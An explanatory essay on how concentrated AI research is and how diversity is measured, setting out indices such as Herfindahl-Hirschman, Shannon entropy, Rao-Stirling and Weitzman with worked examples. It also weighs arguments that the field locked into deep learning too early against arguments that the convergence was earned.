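# How narrow human AI research has become, and whether automated research would narrow it further

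## How the diversity of a research field is measured

Since the early 2010s, much artificial intelligence (AI) research has centered on a single family of methods, and some scholars of science and technology worry that the field has become too uniform. AI systems have recently begun to do research themselves, proposing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results with little human direction. These automated researchers might explore a narrower range than people do. Assessing both concerns requires measuring how similar the work of human AI researchers already is and deciding what to compare automated research against.

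The human baseline is how concentrated human AI research already is. Without this baseline, a finding that AI systems keep returning to the same few ideas means little, because people do the same.

### The methods of AI in brief

In the 1950s AI researchers worked mostly with symbolic methods, which express knowledge as statements and derive conclusions from them by logical rules. In the 1980s they built expert systems, which held human specialists' rules of thumb. Statistical machine learning replaced hand-written rules with programs that infer patterns from examples. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that uses networks of artificial neurons arranged in many layers. Training adjusts the strength of the links between neurons to improve the network's predictions.

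*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts three breakthroughs since then. AlexNet, a network for recognising images, began the deep learning era in 2012. The Transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, made it practical to process language at scale. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are Transformers trained on very large bodies of text. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), a study of AI preprints up to 2020, takes the whole sequence as a sign that there has always been more than one way to build an AI system.

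These labels are nested. Large language models are a kind of deep learning, which is a kind of machine learning, so the number of approaches in the field depends on how broadly one defines an approach.

### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) reviewed how ecologists, economists and energy planners define diversity and found that their definitions rest on the same three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the whole is spread across them, and disparity is how different the types are from one another.

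None of these properties is enough on its own to measure diversity. A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, even though the beetle community has greater variety. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than one that draws equally on three similar sources.

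The example from here on is an imaginary AI field with four topics: language models, image recognition, statistical inference and automated theorem proving. At first, each topic has 25% of the work. Later, language models have 70% and the other three have 10% each. Variety has not changed, since there are still four topics, but balance has fallen because the work is spread less evenly among them.

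### From abstracts to topic shares

Papers aren't labelled with the share of each topic in them, so analysts estimate it, usually with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that occur together into topics. The analyst removes very common words from the abstracts and fits the model. The model gives each topic a list of words with their probabilities, so "privacy", "private" and "differential" might have high probabilities in one topic, and "theorems" and "proofs" in another. The model also gives each paper a mix of topics. An abstract about a language model that writes proofs might be 0.6 language models and 0.4 theorem proving. Averaging the mixes of all the papers in a year gives each topic's share of the field that year, written $p_i$ for topic $i$.

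The best-known topic model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, requires the analyst to choose the number of topics beforehand. Gerlach, Peixoto and Altmann (2017), in *A network approach to topic models*, object that it offers no proper way to make that choice and that its statistical assumptions fit real texts badly. Their method treats the texts as a network of words and documents and searches it for communities, which determines the number of topics automatically. Klinger and colleagues used this method, then repeated their analysis with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a sensible check because their results depend on the topics. Either way, some judgement is still needed, because topic models also produce groups of stock academic phrases (such as "using demonstrates previously reported"), and somebody has to decide which of these to discard.

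### Measures of evenness

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The sum of the squared topic shares equals the chance that two random draws from the field land on the same topic, so a higher value means less diversity. With four equal topics, the sum is $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is $0.49 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.52$. Competition authorities apply the same sum to firms' market shares, and ecologists call it the Simpson index.

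Shannon entropy runs the other way, with higher values for more even distributions:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The unit is the bit, and the number of bits is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the topic of a random piece of work. Four equally common topics take two questions, hence 2 bits. The uneven field has about 1.36 bits, because asking "Is it language models?" is enough to identify the topic 70% of the time.

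The highest possible entropy grows with the number of topics $n$, so analysts often divide by that maximum to get normalised entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log_2 n}$$

In the example, this quantity falls from 1 to 0.68. Hackett, Leahey and colleagues (2021), in *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, call it evenness and compute it for the topics within single ecology papers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies it to AI systems doing research. The study sorts each method the systems propose into one of seven to ten families, takes the entropy over a moving window of 41 proposals, and divides by the maximum possible entropy so that problems with different numbers of families can be compared.

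Entropy in bits is hard to picture. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) recommends converting it to an effective number of types, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. For the four topics, this number falls from 4 to about 2.6.

The effective number can mislead. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models to write metaphors about time and labelled what each one compared time to. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread thinly over many other images. The effective number was 1.86, close to the value that two equally common metaphors would give. Reporting the largest share next to the effective number is an easy way to show the imbalance.

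The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, adds up the differences between all pairs of shares:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \sum_j |p_i - p_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 for the even field and 0.45 for the uneven one, and its maximum with four topics is 0.75. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, argues that it measures only balance, not variety. Lu and colleagues use it without a topic model. They take the ten most distinctive words of each abstract, pool them by year, and compute how unequally the year's attention is distributed among those words.

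### Measures that include distance

So far theorem proving and image recognition count as equally far from language models. Rao-Stirling diversity drops that assumption. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance $d_{ij}$ between them and adds up the results:

$$D = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

Rao proposed the underlying formula in 1982, and researchers who study publication data added Stirling's name after his 2007 paper, a history that *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) traces. The distances usually come from the papers themselves: two topics are close if they often turn up in the same paper. (Some authors count every pair twice. All values then double and no comparison changes.)

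Suppose a field has four topics, including language models, image recognition and statistical inference. Language models and image recognition are 0.2 apart because both rely on deep learning, and every other pair is 0.8 apart. If the topics have equal shares of the work, the Rao-Stirling value is 0.26. If language models have 70% and the other three have 10% each, it falls to 0.15. If statistical inference has the 70% instead, the value is 0.19, because that topic is far from all the others. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the entropy are the same whichever topic has the 70%, because they don't take distance into account.

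The distances also make Rao-Stirling diversity less sensitive to how the analyst divides the field into topics. If the analyst merges language models and image recognition into one topic, the shares in the even field become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 0.25 to 0.375, though nobody has changed what they work on, while Rao-Stirling diversity falls only from 0.26 to 0.25. This is a strong reason to prefer Rao-Stirling diversity for AI, because the field's topic labels don't nest cleanly.

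*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* points out that the formula has only two terms, a Herfindahl-type term and a distance term, so a change in the total does not reveal whether variety or balance has changed. Van Dam objects that three topics that all share one technique can have the same pairwise distances as three topics in which each pair shares a different technique, and the formula then gives both sets the same value. Van Dam would rank the first set as more diverse because it draws on more techniques in total. Someone who worries about a whole field depending on one technique might rank them the other way round.

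Stirling also wrote a general version, $\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^{\alpha}(p_i p_j)^{\beta}$, in which the two exponents set how much distance and share count. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the shares altogether. The measure that Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, introduced has no shares in it either. It builds up the diversity of a set $S$ one member at a time:

$$V(S) = \max_{i \in S}\left\{ V(S \setminus i) + d(i, S \setminus i) \right\}$$

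Here $S \setminus i$ is the set without member $i$, and $d(i, S \setminus i)$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest relative among the others. A set with one member has a fixed starting value. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, calculated this diversity for the fifteen species of crane, using genetic distances, and showed that it equals the total branch length of a family tree. When a species dies out, diversity falls by roughly the length of its branch. The whooping crane is badly endangered, but losing it would reduce diversity fairly little because it has several close relatives.

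For the four topics, the formula gives 1.8 above the starting value: 0.8 for theorem proving, 0.8 for statistical inference, and 0.2 for the short branch between language models and image recognition. This sum doesn't depend on how much work each topic gets. It is 1.8 whether language models take up 0.7 of the field or 0.99, as long as somebody works on the other three topics and the distances stay the same. It drops by 0.8 only when papers on theorem proving stop appearing altogether. Weitzman diversity is therefore a poor way to detect concentration, but it does show whether the field still keeps alternatives it could return to.

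### Fewer topics, less even attention, fewer organisations

People who say that AI research is narrowing can mean that topics are disappearing, that attention is less evenly spread across topics, or that fewer organisations do the work. These changes can happen separately. For example, a growing field can easily gain topics while its attention becomes less evenly spread.

Suppose the even field publishes 100 papers, 25 on each topic. Some years later it publishes 1,000, with 700 on language models and 50 on each of six other topics, three of them new. Every old topic now has at least twice as many papers as before. The last column of the table describes this larger field.

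| Measure | Four equal topics | 0.7 and three of 0.1 | 0.7 and six of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.505 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Effective number of topics | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Lu and colleagues describe something similar in computer science, where the limit on the number of active ideas rose after each breakthrough, while attention became less evenly spread across keywords after 2017.

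The fields in the last two columns have the same leading topic with the same share. The field with seven topics is more diverse by entropy, but the field with four is more diverse by normalised entropy and the Gini coefficient, because a longer tail of small topics makes a distribution less even. A rising Gini coefficient for keywords may therefore mean that the leading words have taken a larger share, or only that there are more rare words.

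A Herfindahl-Hirschman index of laboratories' shares of papers measures how concentrated research is among organisations, not how varied its topics are. If a single company produced all the papers and divided them equally among the four topics, the index would be 1, its maximum, but topic entropy would also be at its maximum of 2 bits.

A field can also narrow while every laboratory in it broadens. Suppose four laboratories of equal size each work on a different topic, so the field has 4 effective topics and each laboratory has 1. If every laboratory then puts 0.7 of its effort into language models and 0.1 into each of the other three topics, each laboratory rises from 1 effective topic to 2.6, while the field falls from 4 to 2.6. Klinger and colleagues found hints of this in their data, where organisations tended to broaden slightly from year to year while the field as a whole did not.

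Van Dam describes how ecologists separate the levels. The effective number for the whole equals the average effective number within each part multiplied by a number for the differences between parts. The laboratories began with $1 \times 4$ and ended with $2.6 \times 1$, so they no longer differed from one another.

### What makes a fair human baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues collected their metaphors to test an earlier claim that language models have converged into an "Artificial Hivemind". Their main objection is that similarity must be judged against a suitable baseline. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers to unrelated requests typically score 0.11, so any two answers to the same request look alike by comparison. But answers to the same request score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express plainly different ideas. After correcting for this, the excess similarity was smaller but still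 real. However, the study compared model answers only with other model answers. People have called time a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does the same may have lost its range or may be faithfully copying a human habit. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human answers to the same request.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared human ideas with those of language models, using 11,683 published papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it, then gave only those works to language models and asked for a new idea. They used the published paper as the human answer. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested, sorted every idea, including its own, into one of seven kinds of motivation,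 such as a contradiction or a gap in the evidence, and one of seven kinds of method. Human ideas had a normalised entropy of 0.926 for motivation and 0.920 for method.

Those numbers are high. The first is equivalent to about six equally common kinds of motivation out of seven. But the numbers do not show that human AI research is diverse in its subjects, since researchers who all trained Transformers could still spread their papers evenly over contradictions, evidence gaps and the other kinds of motivation. The figures also pool machine learning with physics, chemistry and biology. Each human idea comes from a different paper, while each model's score comes from one system answering thousands of times. That is the right comparison if the fear is that one model will do a whole field's work, but it is less apt if many different systems will share the work.

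Measured diversity also depends on the level of detail at which papers are compared. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), human papers matched one another far more often on the problem they addressed than on the approach they took, so the same researchers look more alike when compared by problem than by approach. Sample size also affects the result, since a larger set of papers will cover more topics by chance alone. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) deals with this by drawing one human paper for every AI-generated idea and comparing them within the same research area.

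*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing the general abilities of AI systems, recommends that people do the same tasks as the systems, with the same instructions and tools. Comparing published papers with newly generated AI proposals falls short of that standard, because only the papers have been through experiments and peer review. The framework also recommends sampling people from the general adult population, which makes sense for everyday abilities, but a comparison of research ability should sample researchers.

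Human work made without AI is also becoming hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which crowd workers answered three of their prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they left the results out. Recent papers have a milder version of the same problem, because many researchers now work with AI tools. A baseline from before chatbots were widely used avoids this problem, but the field worked on different things then.

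## The case that AI research settled on deep learning too early

Concentration harms a field only if the field loses something by it. Some economists, social scientists and AI researchers think this has happened in AI research. They argue that the field committed to deep learning before anyone could know whether another approach would do better, and that each further year of investment makes changing course more expensive.

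Klinger and colleagues call this a "premature narrowing" and borrow a story from economic history in which a powerful but flawed technology gains momentum, people explore fewer alternatives, and they regret this once its full drawbacks become clear. The fullest recent statement of the view is the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026), by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues. They criticize benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare their systems, more than deep learning itself. They don't think benchmarks were a mistake, but they argue that when a single rule determines which work counts, "ideas that do not fit it have nowhere to persist".

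### How a technology gets locked in

Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of events as well as the merits of the options. Paul David's classic example, from 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, and offices bought machines with the layout that most typists knew, so QWERTY stayed in use whether or not it was the best.

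Brian Arthur traced such cases to increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose method A is worth 10 to a newcomer and method B is worth 12, and every existing user of a method adds 1 to its value by writing software and teaching students. If the first three people choose A, perhaps because its software was ready first, A is then worth 13 and B is still worth 12. The fourth person sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after that. This is called lock-in. A stays dominant because others have already invested in it, although B would be worth more with the same number of users.

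Klinger and colleagues cite nuclear power as a real example of an industry settling on a technology too soon. Early military demand led it to adopt light-water reactors, a design less suitable for civilian use.

In AI, software, chips, datasets and trained people build up around a method. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 critique of how the field compares methods, adds tuning to the list. Once a method becomes fashionable, more people search for its best settings and its scores rise. The paper warns that researchers then mistake a popular method for a better one. Someone proposing a different method has to explain a new idea and also match the scores of methods that others have spent years refining.

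Klinger and colleagues give three reasons to keep developing alternatives to deep learning. The first is resilience. If a dominant technology turns out to have a serious defect, people need something to switch to, as they did when the damage from burning oil became clear. Deep learning's known weaknesses include unreliable behaviour in situations unlike its training data. The second reason is inclusion, since a method that suits advertising, where data is plentiful, may suit education or medicine badly. This reason has weakened since they wrote, because language models can take on many tasks from a few examples. The third is recombination, since new technologies often combine ideas from separate traditions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead through possible moves.

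These reasons require only that the alternatives survive in usable form, not that they have an equal share of the work. Weitzman's measure tracks that kind of survival better than entropy does.

### Neural networks as the neglected alternative

The main historical evidence is deep learning itself, because neural networks were a minority interest for decades. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. Enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but a small number of researchers kept working on neural networks through both "AI winters". In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the widest gap between groups, did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and most of the field moved to them.

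Lotfi and colleagues describe several ideas that survived this period despite being out of fashion. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, in 1997. It gathered citations slowly for a decade and later powered voice assistants. Researchers had also tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until computing power, data and training methods caught up. Benchmarks eventually showed that neural translation was better, but they couldn't show it early on.

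Backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's links, has an even less likely origin. Seppo Linnainmaa worked out its mathematical core in a 1970 master's thesis on errors in numerical calculation, which was written in Finnish and didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in a 1974 thesis while trying to model political forecasting. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986. Lotfi and colleagues call this exaptation, biologists' word for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Nobody in 1970 could have written a benchmark that picked out Linnainmaa's thesis. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark-driven selection has exploited existing ideas more than it has produced new ones.

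Some researchers outside the mainstream take hope from this. Klinger and colleagues open their paper with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who sees backpropagation as a precedent for his own work and thinks "it might take another couple decades".

The history also suggests that one approach's dominance can be temporary. A few stubborn people were enough to keep neural networks alive while other methods dominated, and the rest of the field switched quickly once the results were good. But this history is a poor guide to how often neglected work succeeds, because it follows an idea that won and leaves out those that researchers were right to drop.

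### Why researchers leave alternatives to someone else

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that even if alternatives are valuable, researchers don't preserve them on their own because whoever works on one bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Here is an invented example. Working on the dominant line pays a researcher 10 and is worth 10 to society. The alternative pays 2, plus a 10% chance of a result worth 200 to the field. The researcher captures only 5% of that result, or 10. The expected value of the alternative is then

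$$\text{to the researcher: } 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 3$$

$$\text{to society: } 2 + 0.1 \times 200 = 22$$

The researcher compares 3 with 10 and stays with the dominant line, though society would gain from a switch. Switching benefits society if the alternative's chance of success is above 4%, but it benefits the researcher only if that chance is above 80%.

However, society wouldn't want everyone to switch. If the field needs only one success and every attempt has an independent 10% chance, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, because someone else may already have succeeded. Nine researchers should move to the alternative, but not a tenth. The example therefore supports a lasting minority working on the alternative, much smaller than half the field.

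Kortum uses electric cars to illustrate why the captured share is so small in Acemoglu's model, in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012). Someone who improves an electric car before there is a mass market earns little at the time, and by the time the market arrives, a competitor will probably have made something better. The early improvement still benefits society because later inventors build on it.

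Kortum also solves a simplified version of the model. Let $h$ be the yearly rate at which alternatives become mainstream, $\lambda$ the overall rate of innovation, $r$ the rate at which people discount the future, and $\zeta$ how many times easier it is to make an advance in the alternative, where more remains undiscovered. When the market supports both lines, the share of research effort that goes to the alternative is

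$$\alpha = \frac{(\zeta - 1)h - r}{\zeta \lambda}$$

When $h = 0.1$, $r = 0.05$, $\zeta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the market puts 10% of research into the alternative. A planner maximizing the benefit to society would put all research there, since advances are easier and never lose their social value to the next advance along the same line. This result is awkward for anyone who uses the model to defend diversity, because although the market does neglect the alternative, the planner's ideal field is even less varied than the market's.

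Kortum also doubts that this mechanism is what holds alternatives back. Electric cars were poor because batteries were poor, and improving batteries takes a large group of people who learn from one another. The problem would then be that each alternative has too few researchers working on it, and spreading a few researchers across many alternatives might keep them all alive without advancing any of them.

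### Races for quick results

Competition can also push researchers towards work that they can finish quickly. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6, where whichever arrives second loses half its value. Society gets 13 if the vaccine comes first (10 + 3) and only 11 if the drug does (6 + 5). But suppose the drug is much easier to find. A firm that finds it first collects the full 6, and then has the same chance as every other firm of finding the vaccine, now worth 5. That chance shrinks as competitors are added, so being first matters more and firms turn to the drug. The model therefore predicts the most distortion in "hot" fields that attract many entrants, as AI does.

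The same economists estimated the effect from firms' choices in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the allocation that was best for society, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. Most of this gap arose because firms could not collect the full social value of a vaccine. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% remained when the economists assumed that firms could collect all of it, and this remainder is due to racing.

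Competition also doesn't always favour easy projects. In an earlier model from *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms race towards easy, less valuable projects, but they also choose difficult ones when they can keep more of the value for themselves. It is therefore unclear whether a race in AI would draw researchers into small improvements to existing AI models or into expensive projects that rivals can't copy.

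### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker proposed a more specific reason for deep learning's success. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for video games, do many such calculations at once. Hooker compares a project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores with a later one that did the same task using two cores and four GPUs. The programming languages that AI researchers favoured in earlier decades, LISP and Prolog, were also better suited to symbolic reasoning than to arithmetic on large grids. Hooker calls the long wait for suitable machines the "lost decades"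 of neural networks. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states, "Without the arrival of GPUs, other AI techniques may have prevailed."

For decades, neural networks had to run on hardware that suited them poorly. They now dominate, and chip makers increasingly design hardware for the dominant methods, which makes other methods slower and more expensive to try. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images whose operations run poorly on standard AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one word at a time. Hardware built for Transformers could hold these models back even if they would be better in the long run. The paper also gives the counterargument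 that specialised hardware speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what already works.

The hardware lottery explains well why deep learning rose when it did, but it is weaker evidence that the wrong method won. A method that runs well on affordable machines has a real advantage, and it is hard to assess whether a rival would have been better on chips nobody built, as Hooker concedes.

### Companies and crowded fields

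Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few large technology companies control, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study modern AI then depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what academics work on and what the public learns about AI. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented. The comparison makes it believable that a wealthy funder can steer a science, but it doesn't show how far companies have steered AI research.

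A field might entrench its leading ideas just by growing, even without a patron. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), the sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans argue that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on famous ones, and that new ideas arrive so fast that they crowd one another out before any is properly considered.

Chu and Evans tested this on about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. For each subject and year, they recorded the number of papers and the Gini coefficient of citations. They also checked how closely the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers matched the next year's, and what share of new papers ever reached the top 0.1%. When a field published more papers, citations were more unequal, the ranking of the most-cited papers changed less, and a new paper was less likely to reach the top 0.1%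 or disrupt existing work. All six predictions held, and Chu and Evans concluded that large fields may be "trapped in existing canon".

These are correlations across very broad subjects. *It's all too much*, a column in *Physics Today*, raises the possibility that averaging over a subject as wide as applied physics could produce a spurious pattern. Chu and Evans raise a more serious problem in their supplementary notes. A young field may try many directions, settle on a productive one, and grow because of it. Success would then explain the link between size and concentration, and their analyses can't rule this out. Whether AI settled on deep learning in this way is the point in dispute. The data also end three years before the Transformer was introduced.

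### What automation might add

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that AI tools could produce scientific monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. This would make science less innovative and more prone to error, and they fear a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

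They described two kinds of monoculture to Scientific American. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists drift towards the questions that AI tools can answer, because the tools make that work faster. In a "monoculture of the knower", AI replaces some of the human thinkers. That narrows the range of human perspectives, so people are less likely to notice a false assumption.

Messeri and Crockett were writing about scientists who use AI, but anyone who already believes in lock-in can easily extend their argument to automated researchers. A system that learned about AI from mainstream papers would learn the dominant methods best. If its developers also rewarded it for benchmark gains, that would strongly encourage it to use those methods. It would then repeat the field's past choices faster than people could.

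The way automated researchers choose what to pursue gives this case some support. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) describes how such a system writes programs to test its ideas and continues with whichever branch gets the best result. In one example, twelve programs that all followed the same description scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on a 160-question test, a spread of two questions. When rival ideas are that close, chance differences in the code can decide which one the system pursues. An unfamiliar method with no well-tested code to copy would presumably suffer most, but the example shows only that the selection is noisy, not that the noise favours deep learning.

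### Whether the field lost a better alternative

In the example with methods A and B, lock-in was a mistake because B was worth 12. Nobody knows the corresponding number for any rival to deep learning. The mechanisms above show how sensible people could settle on an inferior method and stay with it, but not that AI researchers did. Most of what the mechanisms predict (specialised chips, better software, crowds of researchers, a stable list of famous papers) would also follow if deep learning were the best method available. The OECD essay, which favours public support for alternatives, acknowledges that concentration might just be saving researchers from dead ends.

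Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't identify the lost discoveries. They compare this to conservation biology, where nobody can say which extinct species would have proved essential, yet most people accept the case for protecting biodiversity. The comparison is a fair argument for pursuing some alternatives as insurance, but it doesn't settle how much effort to put into them. In the worked example, that depended on whether the alternative's chance of success was above or below 4%. An abandoned research idea is also easier to recover than an extinct species. Linnainmaa's thesis was still available when people needed it, although the skills and communities around an idea can disappear even if the document survives.

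Their better argument is that the field's goals have expanded. They accept that benchmark-driven research succeeded at making machines behave intelligently. But the field now also wants machines that are safe, interpretable and aligned with human values, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure any of these. Success at the old problem is therefore weak evidence that the same methods and tests will solve the new ones, even if there was never a better route to capable AI. This is a good reason to support some work that scores badly today, but it gives funders little help in choosing which work to support.

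## The case that concentration on deep learning was earned

A field can also converge because its members have found something that works. On this view, AI researchers moved to deep learning after it beat other methods in open competition, and they then progressed faster because they were working on the same thing.

### Why agreement helps a science

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic defence of convergence in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he argued that a science becomes productive when its members stop debating fundamentals. In the early eighteenth century, several schools explained electricity in different ways, and every writer had to begin from first principles. Once most researchers accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory, they could take the basics for granted, build special equipment and study a few phenomena in much greater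 detail.

Kuhn called a shared model of good work a paradigm, and the detailed work that follows from it normal science. He compared normal science to solving puzzles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, people doing a crossword expect it to have a solution and know roughly how to look for one, so they can steadily accumulate answers.

Kuhn admitted that normal science has "drastically restricted vision" and that scientists often resist new theories. But he thought the restrictions were essential, because a scientist who stops to examine every odd result gets little done. For about sixty years, for example, Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but few took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error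 was in the mathematics used to apply the law.

Kuhn also didn't think that neglecting an idea was always a mistake. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Kuhn didn't count the delay as a failure, because in Aristarchus's time the Earth-centred system had no problems that a Sun-centred one would have fixed. He wrote that retooling is "an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". Someone who agrees could use the same argument to defend the years when most AI researchers ignored neural networks.

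But Kuhn's defence depends on researchers losing confidence in a paradigm and trying alternatives when it keeps failing at a problem that matters. If more computing power nearly always improves deep learning's results slightly, researchers may never meet the kind of failure that would make them look elsewhere, even if another method would do better.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for convergence from within AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He argues that this is because computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

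Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 on a test and never improves, while a general program scores 40 but gains 5 points each time computing power doubles, which happens every two years. The general program is still behind after six years, with a score of 55, but is ahead after ten, with 65. Anyone planning a three-year project would be right to choose the expert program, and a field full of such people would keep backing the method that eventually falls behind.

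Sutton's examples include computer chess. The system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves with special hardware. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to build in a human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly.

That chess system didn't use deep learning, so the essay gives only limited support for concentrating on deep learning. Sutton's lesson supports any general method that improves with more computation. It counts against returning to hand-built expert knowledge, but it would equally support an unfamiliar method that used the same computation better than deep learning does.

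### Thirty years without a common test

The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) wrote the most detailed history of how AI converged, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They drew on archives, publication data and interviews with 45 people, including former students of the early laboratories, government programme managers and research managers at large technology companies. They divide the history into three periods.

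From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, AI researchers pursued very different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neurons. They had no agreed way to tell who was right. The US military research agency now called DARPA gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on clues such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers gave talks.

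Little of this work led to lasting progress. Investors put large sums into expert systems, the results disappointed them, and funding fell sharply in the late 1980s. This period suggests that variety doesn't produce progress by itself, but the evidence is limited because the computers of the time were too weak to try most of the ideas on anything but toy problems.

### How benchmark scores became the measure of progress

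In 1985, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a cheaper way to choose what to fund. Competing teams would run their programs on recordings they hadn't heard before, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods.

The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method that estimates which words most probably produced a series of sounds. The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined.

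Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Critics fear that benchmarks shut out unfashionable methods, but the first of these benchmarks helped one gain acceptance. It also took two years to settle a dispute that decades of argument had left unresolved.

Benchmarks then spread to translation, image recognition and other tasks. For about twenty years, researchers still used a healthy range of methods, since any approach that scored well deserved attention. They also still cared about qualities other than accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how well a method learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these graphs.

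Koch and Peterson regard this history as a challenge to the belief that science needs researchers who choose their own problems. It also fits Kuhn's account of scientific progress less well than it first appears to. He thought scientists progress quickly partly because only their colleagues judge them and they can pick problems they expect to solve, whereas in AI the funder picked both the problems and the test.

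### How deep learning won

The third period began with AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than any rival's. The design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, which had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, but AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet succeeded because it was trained on graphics chips with a dataset of 1.3 million labelled images.

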